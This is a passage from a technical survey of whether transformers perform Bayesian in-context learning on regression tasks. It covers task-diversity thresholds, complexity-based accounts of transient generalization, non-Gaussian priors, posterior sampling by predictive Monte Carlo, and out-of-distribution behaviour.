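The two findings are compatible. Suppose ridge and dMMSE are one unit apart, and a network starts 0.5 units from ridge and 1.2 from dMMSE. If it moves to 0.4 and 1.0, it is closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.15 to 0.20. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in their networks, which approached both predictors but approached dMMSE faster. This suggests that memorization can continue slowly above an apparent threshold. It doesn't show that these networks would ever match dMMSE, and their runs used only about a tenth as many sequences as Raventós and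 colleagues' standard run.

### Does the formula explain the computation?

A weighted average of two predictors can describe a network that doesn't compute either of them separately, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. Their approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a goal under given constraints. They say it doesn't explain how training carries out the trade-off or how a network combines the two solutions.

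They argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression is not Bayes-optimal for the list of training tasks, but it can be the rational choice for part of training if the learner also favours simple predictors and uses its data inefficiently. They therefore cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian.

This reply would explain nothing if the constraints could be chosen separately for each result. But the formula's three numbers, fitted to some runs and training times, also predict others. The factor of five for classification weakens this defence, because adjustments like it would let the account fit any result.

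The formula also departs from Bayes' rule within a context, because its weights depend only on training. A Bayesian who was unsure which of the two priors was right would update the weights after every example. For the earlier list of two tasks, $1$ and $-1$, suppose training has left the two predictors with equal weight. After the example $x = 1$, $y = 4$, dMMSE estimates $w$ as 1 and ridge as 3.2, so the formula gives 2.1. But an output of 4 is nearly 100,000 times more likely under the Gaussian prior than under the list, so the Bayesian would estimate almost exactly 3.2. The paper fits the formula only to sequences from the listed tasks, so it doesn't test contexts like this one.

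### Measuring complexity in the network itself

Carroll and colleagues also explain transient generalization as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measure the complexity of the trained network rather than that of a program. Their measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions.

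Imagine a Bayesian posterior over all possible weights of the network. The probability of a region depends on how well its weights fit the data and on how much of the region fits nearly as well as its best point. For large $N$, the log odds between a region of memorizing solutions and a region of generalizing ones are approximately

$$N\,\Delta L(M) - (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{gen}})\log N.$$

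Here $N$ is the number of data points and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum scales roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks faster as $\epsilon$ decreases.

For example, if the loss rises as $a^2 + b^2$, the good weights form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss depends only on $a$, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The one-layer model in which only the product $vq$ matters also has $\lambda = 1/2$, because its minima lie along a curve. Each weight that affects the loss quadratically thus adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, and a weight that can change freely adds nothing.

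If the memorizing solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 100, the generalizing solution remains favored until $0.01N = 100\log N$, at about 117,000 data points. Halving the loss difference moves the crossover to about 248,000.

Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by running a noisy form of gradient descent from the trained weights, with a restraining force that kept the weights near their starting point. A small average rise in the loss indicates that many nearby weights work about equally well and that $\lambda$ is therefore low.

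The results mostly fit the account. As the list grew, the loss advantage of dMMSE shrank and the coefficient of networks that ended at dMMSE rose, passing that of ridge at about the list length where transient generalization began. The account also explains why networks trained on very short lists never pass through ridge, because for them dMMSE has both lower loss and lower complexity.

The evidence has two gaps. First, the coefficient stopped rising at around 32 tasks, although storing a longer list should take more of the network. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks' approximation of dMMSE was incomplete. Second, no network ended at dMMSE above the threshold, so they could not measure its coefficient there. The claim that dMMSE becomes too complex is therefore untested for the lists on which networks remain at ridge.

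Ordinary training also follows a single path through the space of weights, rather than sampling from a posterior. Carroll and colleagues use the Bayesian formula as an analogy and write that the principle governing real training is still unknown.

### Why some networks stay with ridge

Neither formula produces a permanent threshold. In Wurgaft and colleagues' version, the evidence grows without limit while the penalty is fixed. In Carroll and colleagues', the evidence grows as $N$ and the penalty only as $\log N$. Both therefore imply that dMMSE eventually wins for any finite list, although the wait could be impossibly long. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why a network might stay with ridge:

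- **It may be unable to represent dMMSE well enough to benefit from it.** Their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part.
- **Training may have been too short.** But near the threshold, error on new tasks was lowest long before the end of the run, which gives this explanation little support.
- **It may lose the ability to change.** In an earlier study of a similar network, many weights collapsed towards zero late in training. The complexity estimates of Carroll and colleagues' networks fell at a similar stage, very roughly when networks near the threshold would have had to turn towards dMMSE.

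They reach no firm conclusion. If training does depart from the Bayesian formula here, they suggest calling the result "non-Bayesian pre-training", because the training process, not the in-context prediction, would break Bayes' rule.

Other evidence on capacity is mixed. Raventós and colleagues' threshold didn't move when they widened their network. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider feed-forward layers memorize more, but they compared networks after limited training, so the wider ones may simply have memorized faster.

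*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* separates speed from capacity, using Markov chains rather than regression. Each task is a table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state. A generalizing network estimates the table from the sequence, while a memorizing network identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses the table it stored for that chain.

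The paper finds two thresholds in the number of chains. The lower one depends on which circuit forms first. The generalizing circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. Below the lower threshold, a memorizing circuit takes over before the generalizing circuit forms. Above it, the generalizing circuit forms first, but the network can still memorize the chains later.

The upper threshold, $M_2$, seems to reflect the network's capacity. As the number of chains $M$ approaches $M_2$, the network generalizes for a time that grows roughly as $(M_2 - M)^{-2}$, so halving the gap between $M$ and $M_2$ makes generalization last about four times as long. The proposed explanation is that beyond $M_2$ the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it generalizes indefinitely.

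This differs from Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, in which the crossover time is finite for every finite list as long as the memorizing predictor has a lower loss. If the same pattern holds in regression, the threshold Raventós and colleagues found could be either the lower or the upper one. A network just above the lower threshold would look stable in a short run but memorize in a longer one. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network for eight times as long, and the result favours the upper threshold but isn't conclusive.

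### One linear layer, solved exactly

A single layer of linear attention, which can't compute dMMSE, is an extreme case of limited capacity. It adapts to its training tasks in a way that is simple enough to calculate.

Lu and colleagues analyse a layer that minimizes its squared error on $N$ fixed training sequences. They let the dimension $d$ go to infinity while holding $n/d$, $M/d$ and $N/d^2$ constant, where $n$ is the number of examples per context and $M$ is the number of tasks. It takes on the order of $d$ examples to estimate a task's $d$ weights, $d$ tasks to learn how tasks vary across $d$ directions, and $d^2$ sequences to fit the layer's roughly $d^2$ weights.

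Their measure of memorization is the layer's error on new tasks minus its error on listed ones. For noiseless data, long contexts and plenty of training sequences, this gap has a very simple form when the outputs have a variance of 1:

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} 1 - M/d & \text{if } M < d\\ 0 & \text{if } M > d\end{cases}$$

Seventy-five tasks in 100 dimensions span only 75 of them, and training does not determine how the layer handles the other 25. On average, a new task has a quarter of its squared length in those directions, and the layer misses that part. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, no such directions remain. With shorter contexts the change is smoother, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/M$. For dMMSE, by contrast, the number of tasks needed to make the gap small grows exponentially with $d$.

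Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations match its predictions closely.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, ask how much data it takes to find the best layer. Their layer predicts with $x^\top B X^\top y$, and gradient descent adjusts $B$ on $M$ tasks, using one sequence from each. They prove that, apart from a part that vanishes quickly, the layer's excess error is at most on the order of

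$$\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{M/\log M}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is at most $d^2$, which it reaches when the inputs vary equally in all directions and $M$ is large. It can be far smaller when most of the variation lies in a few directions, and then the number of tasks needed doesn't have to grow with $d$.

Wu and colleagues' requirement of about $d^2$ tasks is consistent with Lu and colleagues' requirement of about $d$. In Wu and colleagues' setting no task appears twice, so the number of tasks is also the number of sequences, and Lu and colleagues need about $d^2$ sequences too. Because tasks don't repeat in that setting, the bound can't explain why a network that sees the same tasks repeatedly doesn't memorize them.

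Wu and colleagues also compare the best layer with ridge. The two predictors differ, but their errors are of the same order if the test contexts are about as long as the training contexts and the noise is at least comparable to the signal. The noise condition matters because in the earlier noiseless example the best layer made sizeable errors, while ridge would have made none.

A layer can also do worse than ridge regression when its context is shorter than in training. Suppose the input variance along the $i$th direction falls as $1/i^2$, and a layer trained on contexts of 400 examples gets only 100. Up to constants, the error is 0.1 for ridge and 0.2 for the layer.

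### From one layer to deep networks

Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. When they plotted the gap against $M/d$, the curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided, and the gap approached zero at a ratio somewhat below one. This supports the idea that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the dimension, as Raventós and colleagues found in much larger networks.

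Other work extends the linear theory to more varied tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) lets the training tasks vary more in some directions than in others. Success then depends on how well the training tasks line up with the test tasks, not only on how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) makes a similar point about how much of the task space the training tasks cover.

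In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces. They prove that less overlap between the subspaces improves generalization in linear attention and shortens the early plateau in the loss. Diversity can therefore affect how soon a generalizing solution appears, as well as which solution has the lower loss.

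*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) considers outputs that are a nonlinear function of a single combination of the inputs. It compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its features, in 24 dimensions and with 24 to 192 training tasks. For both learners, more training tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. The learner with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks, while the one that learns its features mainly improved on new tasks.

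The linear theory does not predict where the threshold lies in a deep network. For one linear layer, the transition comes at one task per dimension. Carroll and colleagues' transformers needed a few dozen tasks per dimension to keep behaving like ridge regression, and the largest of Raventós and colleagues' networks needed about 2,000 per dimension. Lu and colleagues' small transformers did not need so many, but they trained thousands of times on a fixed set of sequences (4,000 in 20 dimensions), whereas the other two groups generated new sequences at every step.

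The transitions likely differ because only the deep softmax networks can store tasks individually. The linear layer cannot, so it generalizes as soon as its training tasks span the space. Deep softmax networks closely match dMMSE when they have few training tasks, which indicates that they can store them. Whether these networks keep matching ridge regression therefore depends on how fast they can memorize the tasks and how many they can hold, as well as on whether the tasks span the space.

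## Do models use the prior and posterior as a Bayesian would?

When tasks are drawn from a Gaussian, ridge regression gives the posterior mean, and gradient descent stopped at the right step gives nearly the same predictions. A network that agrees with ridge regression might therefore be using its prior as a Bayesian would, or it might just be running an iterative method for a suitable number of steps. Non-Gaussian priors distinguish these possibilities much better because they make the Bayes-optimal prediction non-linear in the outputs.

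### Why the shape of the prior matters

Take a single weight and one example at $x = 1$, so that $y$ is the weight plus noise. Whatever the prior, the posterior mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid y] = y + \sigma^2 \frac{d}{dy}\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the density of outputs across all tasks. If the posterior mean is linear in $y$, then $\log p(y)$ is quadratic and the outputs follow a Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, this happens only when $w$ is Gaussian too. Every other prior gives a curve.

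Gradient descent from zero gives a straight line if its step sizes don't depend on the outputs. Ridge regression also gives a straight line, which is $0.8y$ here when the noise variance is 0.25 and the prior variance is 1.

The table compares ridge with the posterior mean under two other priors that also have mean 0 and variance 1. One is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The other is a sparse prior, where the weight is zero with probability 80% and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 5.

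| Output y | Ridge | Posterior mean, Laplace prior | Posterior mean, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| Average squared error | 0.200 (under any of these priors) | 0.190 | 0.088 |

Under the sparse prior, an output of 0.5 is probably noise, so the estimate is close to zero. An output of 2 almost certainly comes from a non-zero weight, and the estimate is 94% of the output. The ridge estimate is 80% of the output in both cases. No fixed multiple of $y$ has an average error below 0.2, so a network trained on sparse tasks can more than halve its error by using a nonlinear estimator. With the Laplace prior, doing so would reduce the error by only 5%.

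### Sparse tasks and sign vectors

Garg and colleagues' original experiments included sparse tasks, in which only three of the 20 weights were non-zero. The transformer's error was close to that of the Lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal repeated this experiment in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) and added other priors, again without noise. They trained their standard 12-layer network for 500,000 steps.

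In one variant, every weight was either $+1$ or $-1$. In another, the 100 weights formed a $10 \times 10$ matrix of rank one. For each variant, a classical method finds the weights from fewer examples than least squares needs. The transformers also needed fewer examples than least squares, and their errors closely followed those of the classical methods. On the rank-one matrices, a larger network did better than the classical method.

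These networks exploit the structure of their tasks, so they can't be using ridge regression or plain gradient descent on the context. But matching the Lasso is different from matching the posterior mean, because the Lasso finds the most probable weights under a Laplace prior, whereas the best prediction here is the posterior mean under the sparse prior.

There are only 1,140 ways to choose which three of the 20 weights are nonzero. Without noise, a wrong choice can fit three examples perfectly but, with probability one, can't fit a fourth. The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore makes no error once it has four examples. Panwar and colleagues cite a recovery bound of about 15 examples for methods like the Lasso, and in a case they plot, the transformer's implied weights show the sparse pattern only with more than ten. One could compute the exact posterior mean by solving 1,140 small least-squares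 problems, although they describe it as apparently intractable. Compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor, the transformer uses the prior but is far from optimal.

Sign vectors are an even more extreme case. There are about a million of them in 20 dimensions, and a single noiseless example almost surely identifies the right one, but the transformer's implied weights began to look like signs only after about ten examples. Limited precision can explain this delay, because the candidates' outputs typically lie about 0.00001 apart, and even the best network of Liu and colleagues had errors of around 0.0001.

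Panwar and colleagues also estimated the posterior mean by random sampling for smaller problems, with eight signs or a $4 \times 4$ matrix. The transformers' errors were close to those of this estimate and sometimes slightly lower. No predictor has a lower expected error than the true posterior mean, so the sampled estimate was evidently inexact, as the paper acknowledges.

### A mixture with an exact answer

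The paper's most convincing test uses a prior for which the posterior mean has a formula. There are ten weights. The first is $+3$ or $-3$ with equal probability, and the others come from a standard Gaussian. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of two predictions, one for each value of the first weight:

$$\hat w = \beta_+\, \hat w_+ + \beta_-\, \hat w_-$$

Here $\hat w_+$ is the posterior mean if the first weight is $+3$, and $\beta_+$ is the probability of that value given the context. After one example, the estimate of the first weight is

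$$3\tanh\!\big(3x_1 y / v\big),$$

where $x_1$ is the first input and $v$ is the sum of the squares of the other nine. With $x_1 = 1$ and $v = 9$, an output of 1 gives 0.96, an output of 3 gives 2.28 and an output of 6 gives 2.89. A method that is linear in the outputs can't produce this curve.

Panwar and colleagues computed a transformer's implied weights from its predictions for 20 queries. These weights almost exactly matched the posterior mean at every context length. With fewer than ten examples, the transformer's error was well below that of least squares.

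Two further checks concern the probabilities $\beta$. In the first, the researchers set $x_1 = 0$ in every example, so the context contained no information about the first weight. The transformer's estimate of that weight stayed near zero, the average of $+3$ and $-3$, however many examples it received. In the second, they trained a network on tasks in which $+3$ was twice as likely as $-3$. Its estimate started at 1, the prior mean, $3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}$.

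Together, these results are good evidence that the network's predictions follow both the prior and its update by the data. The paper also argues that a transformer doesn't need to recognize a task before solving it, because the formula combines both steps. That doesn't follow from the predictions, because a network could compute $\hat w_+$ and $\hat w_-$ separately, measure how well each fits, and average them accordingly. This would be a soft version of the algorithm selection that Bai and colleagues constructed.

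### Laplace and heavy-tailed priors

Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment on the number of training tasks, this time drawing the regression weights from a Laplace prior. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and above it, more training lowered the error on new tasks. They conclude that the networks learn the optimal estimator for both the Laplace and Gaussian priors.

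The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Its "Bayes-optimal" baseline was another transformer, trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, rather than the exact posterior mean. The comparison shows that training on a long list of tasks works about as well as training on an unlimited supply, but both networks could have the same shortcomings. The Laplace prior also makes it hard to detect a network that has learned only the mean and variance of its tasks. In the one-weight example, ridge's error is only 5% above the optimum, so such a network would look nearly optimal. Distinguishing it from a network that uses the full Laplace prior would require comparing predictions with the exact Laplace posterior mean, or rescaling the outputs and checking whether the predictions respond nonlinearly.

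Priors with still heavier tails should matter most for unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse how quickly a Bayesian learner identifies a task $w^*$ that is rare under its prior $\pi$. Their bound on the average error after $n$ examples is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\pi(w^*)},$$

plus terms that depend less on the prior. For one weight, five standard deviations from the mean, the logarithm is 13.4 under a Gaussian. It is only 7.0 under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, because the tails of that distribution fall off much more slowly. By this bound, a learner with the Gaussian prior needs roughly twice as many examples.

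A second bound, on the gap between a network's error on its training sequences and its error on new ones, is weaker for heavy-tailed priors. Rare, extreme tasks dominate some training sets and are missing from others, so the network needs more tasks to learn the distribution reliably.

To test these predictions, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, or from a Gaussian, all with equal variance. They then shifted the centre of the test tasks away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, networks trained on lighter tails did best for small shifts, and those trained on heavier tails did best for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

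The trends agree with the theory, but they also fit a much less specific explanation. Heavy-tailed training includes more tasks with large weights, and almost any learner handles large weights better after training on them. The theorem about unusual tasks assumes that the network is Bayes-optimal, so the experiment isn't strong evidence for that assumption.

### Curves, and where networks fall short

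Panwar and colleagues also trained transformers on curves, each a weighted sum of fixed features such as sine and cosine waves. If the weights are Gaussian, the posterior mean is non-linear in $x$ but still linear in $y$, so gradient descent on transformed inputs, as in von Oswald and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, could match it. These experiments test whether the network has learned the right features, but are a weaker test of how it treats the prior.

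A variation on the wave experiment does test the prior. When every training curve could contain all ten frequencies, a network that had seen two examples gave all the frequencies similar weight. The researchers then trained on a mixture of ten families, the first containing only the lowest frequency, the second the lowest two, and so on, so that the lowest frequency occurred in all ten families and the highest in only one. With few examples, this network gave more weight to low frequencies, as a Bayesian would. When the training data favoured high frequencies, the bias reversed. The apparent bias towards simple curves therefore came from the training tasks, not the transformer.

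Some networks missed the optimum because they were too small. On a set of step-shaped functions, the standard network had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while a 24-layer network matched the exact solution's 0.07. Transformers did well with random cosine features of one or four inputs, but with ten inputs their error barely fell after about 15 examples and stayed far above the optimum.

Networks departed from the training prior in a different way when the paper varied the number of function families. Each family used ten of the 55 possible products of two inputs, and training covered between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion families. Networks trained on few families did poorly on new ones. Networks trained on many families had almost the same error on new and old families, but only because they had become less accurate on the old ones. Raventós and colleagues found the same departure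 with lists of weight vectors, where each item was a single task rather than a whole family.

### Which algorithms survive

The sparse and mixture results rule out any account in which the network runs ridge regression, Newton's method or fixed-step gradient descent from zero on the raw context. They don't rule out algorithmic accounts in general, because an algorithm can include a prior.

For sparse weights, a standard method is iterative soft-thresholding:

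$$\hat w_{t+1} = \mathrm{soft}_{\eta\lambda}\big(\hat w_t + \eta X^\top (y - X\hat w_t)\big)$$

Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step. The function $\mathrm{soft}_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it would otherwise change sign. Repeating this gives the Lasso solution with penalty $\lambda$. Attention could compute the gradient step and the feed-forward network could do the thresholding. Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that approximates the Lasso in a similar way. This algorithm is a better candidate explanation for the sparse results than exact Bayesian inference, because those networks resembled the Lasso and needed far more examples than the posterior mean does.

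Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks from a Gaussian prior whose variance fell as $1/i^2$ along the $i$th direction, and the transformer's implied weights closely matched the posterior mean. Gradient descent also converges to this posterior mean if one multiplies each step by the prior's covariance matrix. This adjustment is simpler than the one for the mixture with $+3$ and $-3$, which would need two such runs with different starting points and a way to weight the results.

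An algorithm adapted in this way makes the same predictions as the Bayesian account, so further tests with other priors can't distinguish the two. The prior still shows what information the algorithm must contain. Any account of the mixture network has to explain where the network stores the values $+3$ and $-3$ and how it computes the probabilities $\beta$.

Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent appears in small transformers because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that models of that size can implement. Mahankali and colleagues proved something close to this for a single linear layer, but the explanation is less secure in general. Panwar and colleagues argue that gradient descent approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor with more steps. This works for noiseless Gaussian tasks, but on sparse tasks gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest weight vector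 that fits the examples, which is the wrong answer when examples are few.

### Recovering a posterior from predictions

The comparisons so far have concerned only the posterior mean, or the weights it implies. A Bayesian also has a full distribution over tasks, but we can't simply read this distribution off a trained network. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that standard in-context training teaches the posterior predictive directly, with no separate setting for the prior.

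In the earlier example from Aswadi and colleagues, two priors give the same posterior mean of $(0.5, 0.5)$ but very different posteriors. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at that point. Under the prior that favours weights near zero, most of the probability lies near $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, because one non-zero weight is enough to explain the single observation, $y = 1$ at $x = (1, 1)$. Sampling weight vectors from each posterior would show the difference.

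To get such a sample, Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics. It relies on de Finetti's theorem. If the order of the pairs in an endless sequence doesn't affect its probability, the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a task and then generated every pair from it. Least squares on the endless sequence would recover that task. A network that predicts one output after another can generate a long sequence of this kind by itself:

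1. Start with a context, here eight example pairs.
2. Draw a new input at random, and draw its output from the distribution that the network predicts.
3. Add the new pair to the context and repeat until there are 56 new pairs.
4. Fit $w$ to all 64 pairs by least squares. The result is one sample from the network's implied posterior.
5. Return to the original context and start again. The researchers used 100 runs for each context.

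Runs that start with no examples give samples from the implied prior.

The list with two tasks, $1$ and $-1$, shows why this works. With no examples, an ideal network's predicted distribution at $x = 1$ has two peaks, near $1$ and $-1$. If the first sampled output is close to $1$, adding that input and output to the context shifts the network's predictions toward $w = 1$. The outputs it generates from then on reinforce the shift, and the fitted weight ends up near $1$. In about half of the runs, the first outputs match $w = -1$ instead and the fit ends up near $-1$, so uncertainty about the task appears as variation in the fitted weight between runs.

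The method needs a network that predicts a distribution, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the outputs into 256 bins and trained with the log loss instead of squared error. Stopping after 64 pairs adds a small error to the samples. With eight dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, the least-squares fit has a standard error of about 0.07 in each weight, even if the network is perfect.

The first test of the method used coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a context of 5 heads and 27 tails, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Samples from a trained transformer tracked this posterior closely, and its samples given an empty context tracked the uniform prior.

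### What the samples showed

Aswadi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 3.5 million parameters on lists of 1 to 65,536 regression tasks. When the list had eight tasks ($M = 8$), samples from an empty context matched those tasks rather than the Gaussian they were drawn from. After eight examples from a listed task, the samples closely matched the memorizing posterior, which gives each listed task its probability under Bayes' rule.

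When the context came from a new task, however, the samples matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one. Aswadi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network follows neither posterior on such contexts or the conditions for the method fail there, in which case the fitted weights are not samples from any posterior. In similar experiments with urns and Markov chains, contexts from new tasks gave results much like those from listed tasks.

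As the list grew, the regression samples moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one, consistent with the threshold in earlier work. The researchers also followed one network through training with $M = 32$. Its posterior first approached the generalizing one and later moved towards the memorizing one, so transient generalization affects the whole implied distribution, not only its mean.

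In the urn task, even the full distribution for the next draw depends only on the posterior mean of the proportions, so comparing predictions cannot distinguish posteriors with the same mean. With contexts of 16 draws, comparing posteriors showed a transition as the number of training urns increased, but comparing predictions did not.

All this depends on conditions that nobody has verified for these networks. De Finetti's theorem requires the network to assign the same probability to the pairs in any order, which a trained transformer does only approximately. Weaker conditions would be enough, roughly that the network's predictions settle down as it generates more data and don't keep drifting in a predictable direction, but testing them takes a great deal of computation. A later section describes such tests on language models. Aswadi and colleagues argue that where the samples match a known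 posterior, the match is itself evidence for the method. That is reasonable for listed tasks, but it doesn't support using the method on the new tasks at $M = 8$.

The paper describes the result as the prior and posterior that the network has "internalized", which suggests more than the method can show. Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the network's outputs, so any predictor with the same output distributions would give the same samples, whatever it stored internally. The method tests whether the predictions in a long series are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian's would be. This is a stricter test of behaviour than comparing posterior means.

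### Training a transformer to output the posterior

One can also train a transformer to produce the posterior directly. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) built one that reads a dataset and outputs samples of the unknown parameters. At each training step, they drew parameters from the prior and generated a dataset from them. They didn't need to compute the posterior, because the parameters that produced a dataset are a sample from the posterior given that dataset. Ordinary in-context training is Bayesian for the same reason, but its target is the next output instead of the parameters.

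The network produces its samples by flow matching. Let $w$ be the true parameters and $z$ a random Gaussian vector. During training, the network receives the dataset, a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and the point $(1-t)z + tw$ (the paper changes the coefficient of $z$ very slightly). It learns to predict $w - z$, the direction from $z$ to $w$. Many different pairs of $z$ and $w$ can give the same point, so the network learns the average of their directions. To draw a sample, one starts at a new Gaussian vector and follows the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. The resulting distribution can be skewed or have several peaks.

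Reuter and colleagues compared 1,000 such samples per dataset with the exact posterior where they could compute it, and otherwise with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The other column shows the best of several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to each posterior.

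| Problem and data | Transformer | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|
| Seven regression models, synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| Seven regression models, real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Linear regression with a gamma prior, real | 0.610 | 0.705 |
| Factor analysis, synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| Gaussian mixtures, synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 |

The gamma prior is the most relevant case because it is skewed and a Gaussian approximation fits it badly. The transformer came clearly closer to the reference than the variational methods did, although the classifier could still detect a difference. On the mixtures, whose posteriors have several peaks, the classifier detected the difference easily.

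These results show that a transformer can learn to represent a whole posterior fairly well when its training rewards this. They don't show that the networks in the earlier regression experiments did so, since squared error rewards only the posterior mean. Reuter and colleagues also trained a separate network for each statistical model and prior, so no single network learned Bayesian inference in general. When the statistical model had 20 or 50 parameters, the transformer was no better than the variational methods, and its samples got worse as the test data moved away from the training distribution.

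## How models behave outside their training distribution

Most tests so far have used contexts like those in training, where all accurate predictors give nearly the same answers. The candidate predictors differ more when the regression weights are larger than in training, the inputs have a different scale, or the tasks come from a new distribution.

Least squares works on any inputs, as long as the examples determine the weights. Gradient descent also works on new inputs if its step size $\eta$ suits them. Along an eigenvector of the loss's Hessian with eigenvalue $s$, it diverges once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, and a trained network can't easily change $\eta$. Newton's method with a fixed starting scale has a similar limit.

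A Bayes-optimal predictor keeps applying its training prior, so it pulls unusual tasks towards the ones it expects. Unusual inputs shouldn't affect it. The experiments draw inputs independently of $w$, so the distribution of the inputs cancels in Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid X, y) = \frac{p(w)\,p(X)\,p(y \mid X, w)}{\int p(w')\,p(X)\,p(y \mid X, w')\,dw'} = \frac{p(w)\,p(y \mid X, w)}{\int p(w')\,p(y \mid X, w')\,dw'}$$

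For Gaussian tasks, ridge regression with the penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is Bayes-optimal for every input covariance. However, training rewards a model for matching this predictor only on contexts like those in the training data, so a learned approximation could differ from ridge regression on other contexts.

### Doubling the outputs and shuffling the examples

Ridge regression, least squares, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero are all linear in the outputs, so doubling every $y$ doubles the prediction. In a noiseless task, doubling $w$ doubles every $y$, so these methods should all still work with larger weights.

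The second check is to reorder the examples. The data enter these methods only through two sums,

$$X^\top X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad X^\top y = \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

which don't depend on the order. The posterior mean doesn't either, whatever the prior, because the likelihood is a product with one factor per example. One pass of stochastic gradient descent fails this check. With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and a step size of 0.25, it ends at a weight of 1.5 in this order and 1.625 in the other.

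A transformer's predictions can depend on the order of the examples, because its causal mask treats early and late examples differently and GPT-2-style networks add a learned vector for each position. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained such networks on contexts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. The error jumped when a test context was longer than the training contexts, although extra noiseless examples can't hurt least squares. They conjecture that the position vectors are responsible, since those beyond the training length still have their random starting values.

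### Larger weights and larger inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their 20-dimensional, noiseless network on many kinds of unfamiliar context. In one test they multiplied either the weights or all the inputs by a constant. With 40 examples, the errors were:

| Factor | Weights rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
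| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The network narrowly fails the doubling check. If its predictions scaled with the outputs, tripling the weights would raise the squared error at most ninefold, to 0.0054, but the actual error is five times that.

Tripling the inputs also triples the outputs, so the outputs are equally large in both columns of the last row. Yet the error is about 20 times higher in the column where the inputs are larger too. Neither least squares nor the posterior mean would behave this way. Gradient descent with fixed steps might, because it overshoots on large inputs and makes too little progress on small ones.

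Other changes did less damage:

- **Query moved.** Doubling the query alone, or shrinking it to a sixteenth, had little effect. When all the examples had the same pattern of signs and the query usually had another, the error after 40 examples was 0.004. A method that copied from nearby examples would have done much worse.
- **Query orthogonal to the examples.** The network predicted something close to zero, as do minimum-norm least squares and the posterior mean.
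- **Inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace.** The error was 0.0014 after 20 examples, even though $X^\top X$ has no inverse in this case.
- **Skewed inputs.** When the variance along the $i$th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, the network matched least squares for the first ten examples. Its error then levelled off while that of least squares kept falling.
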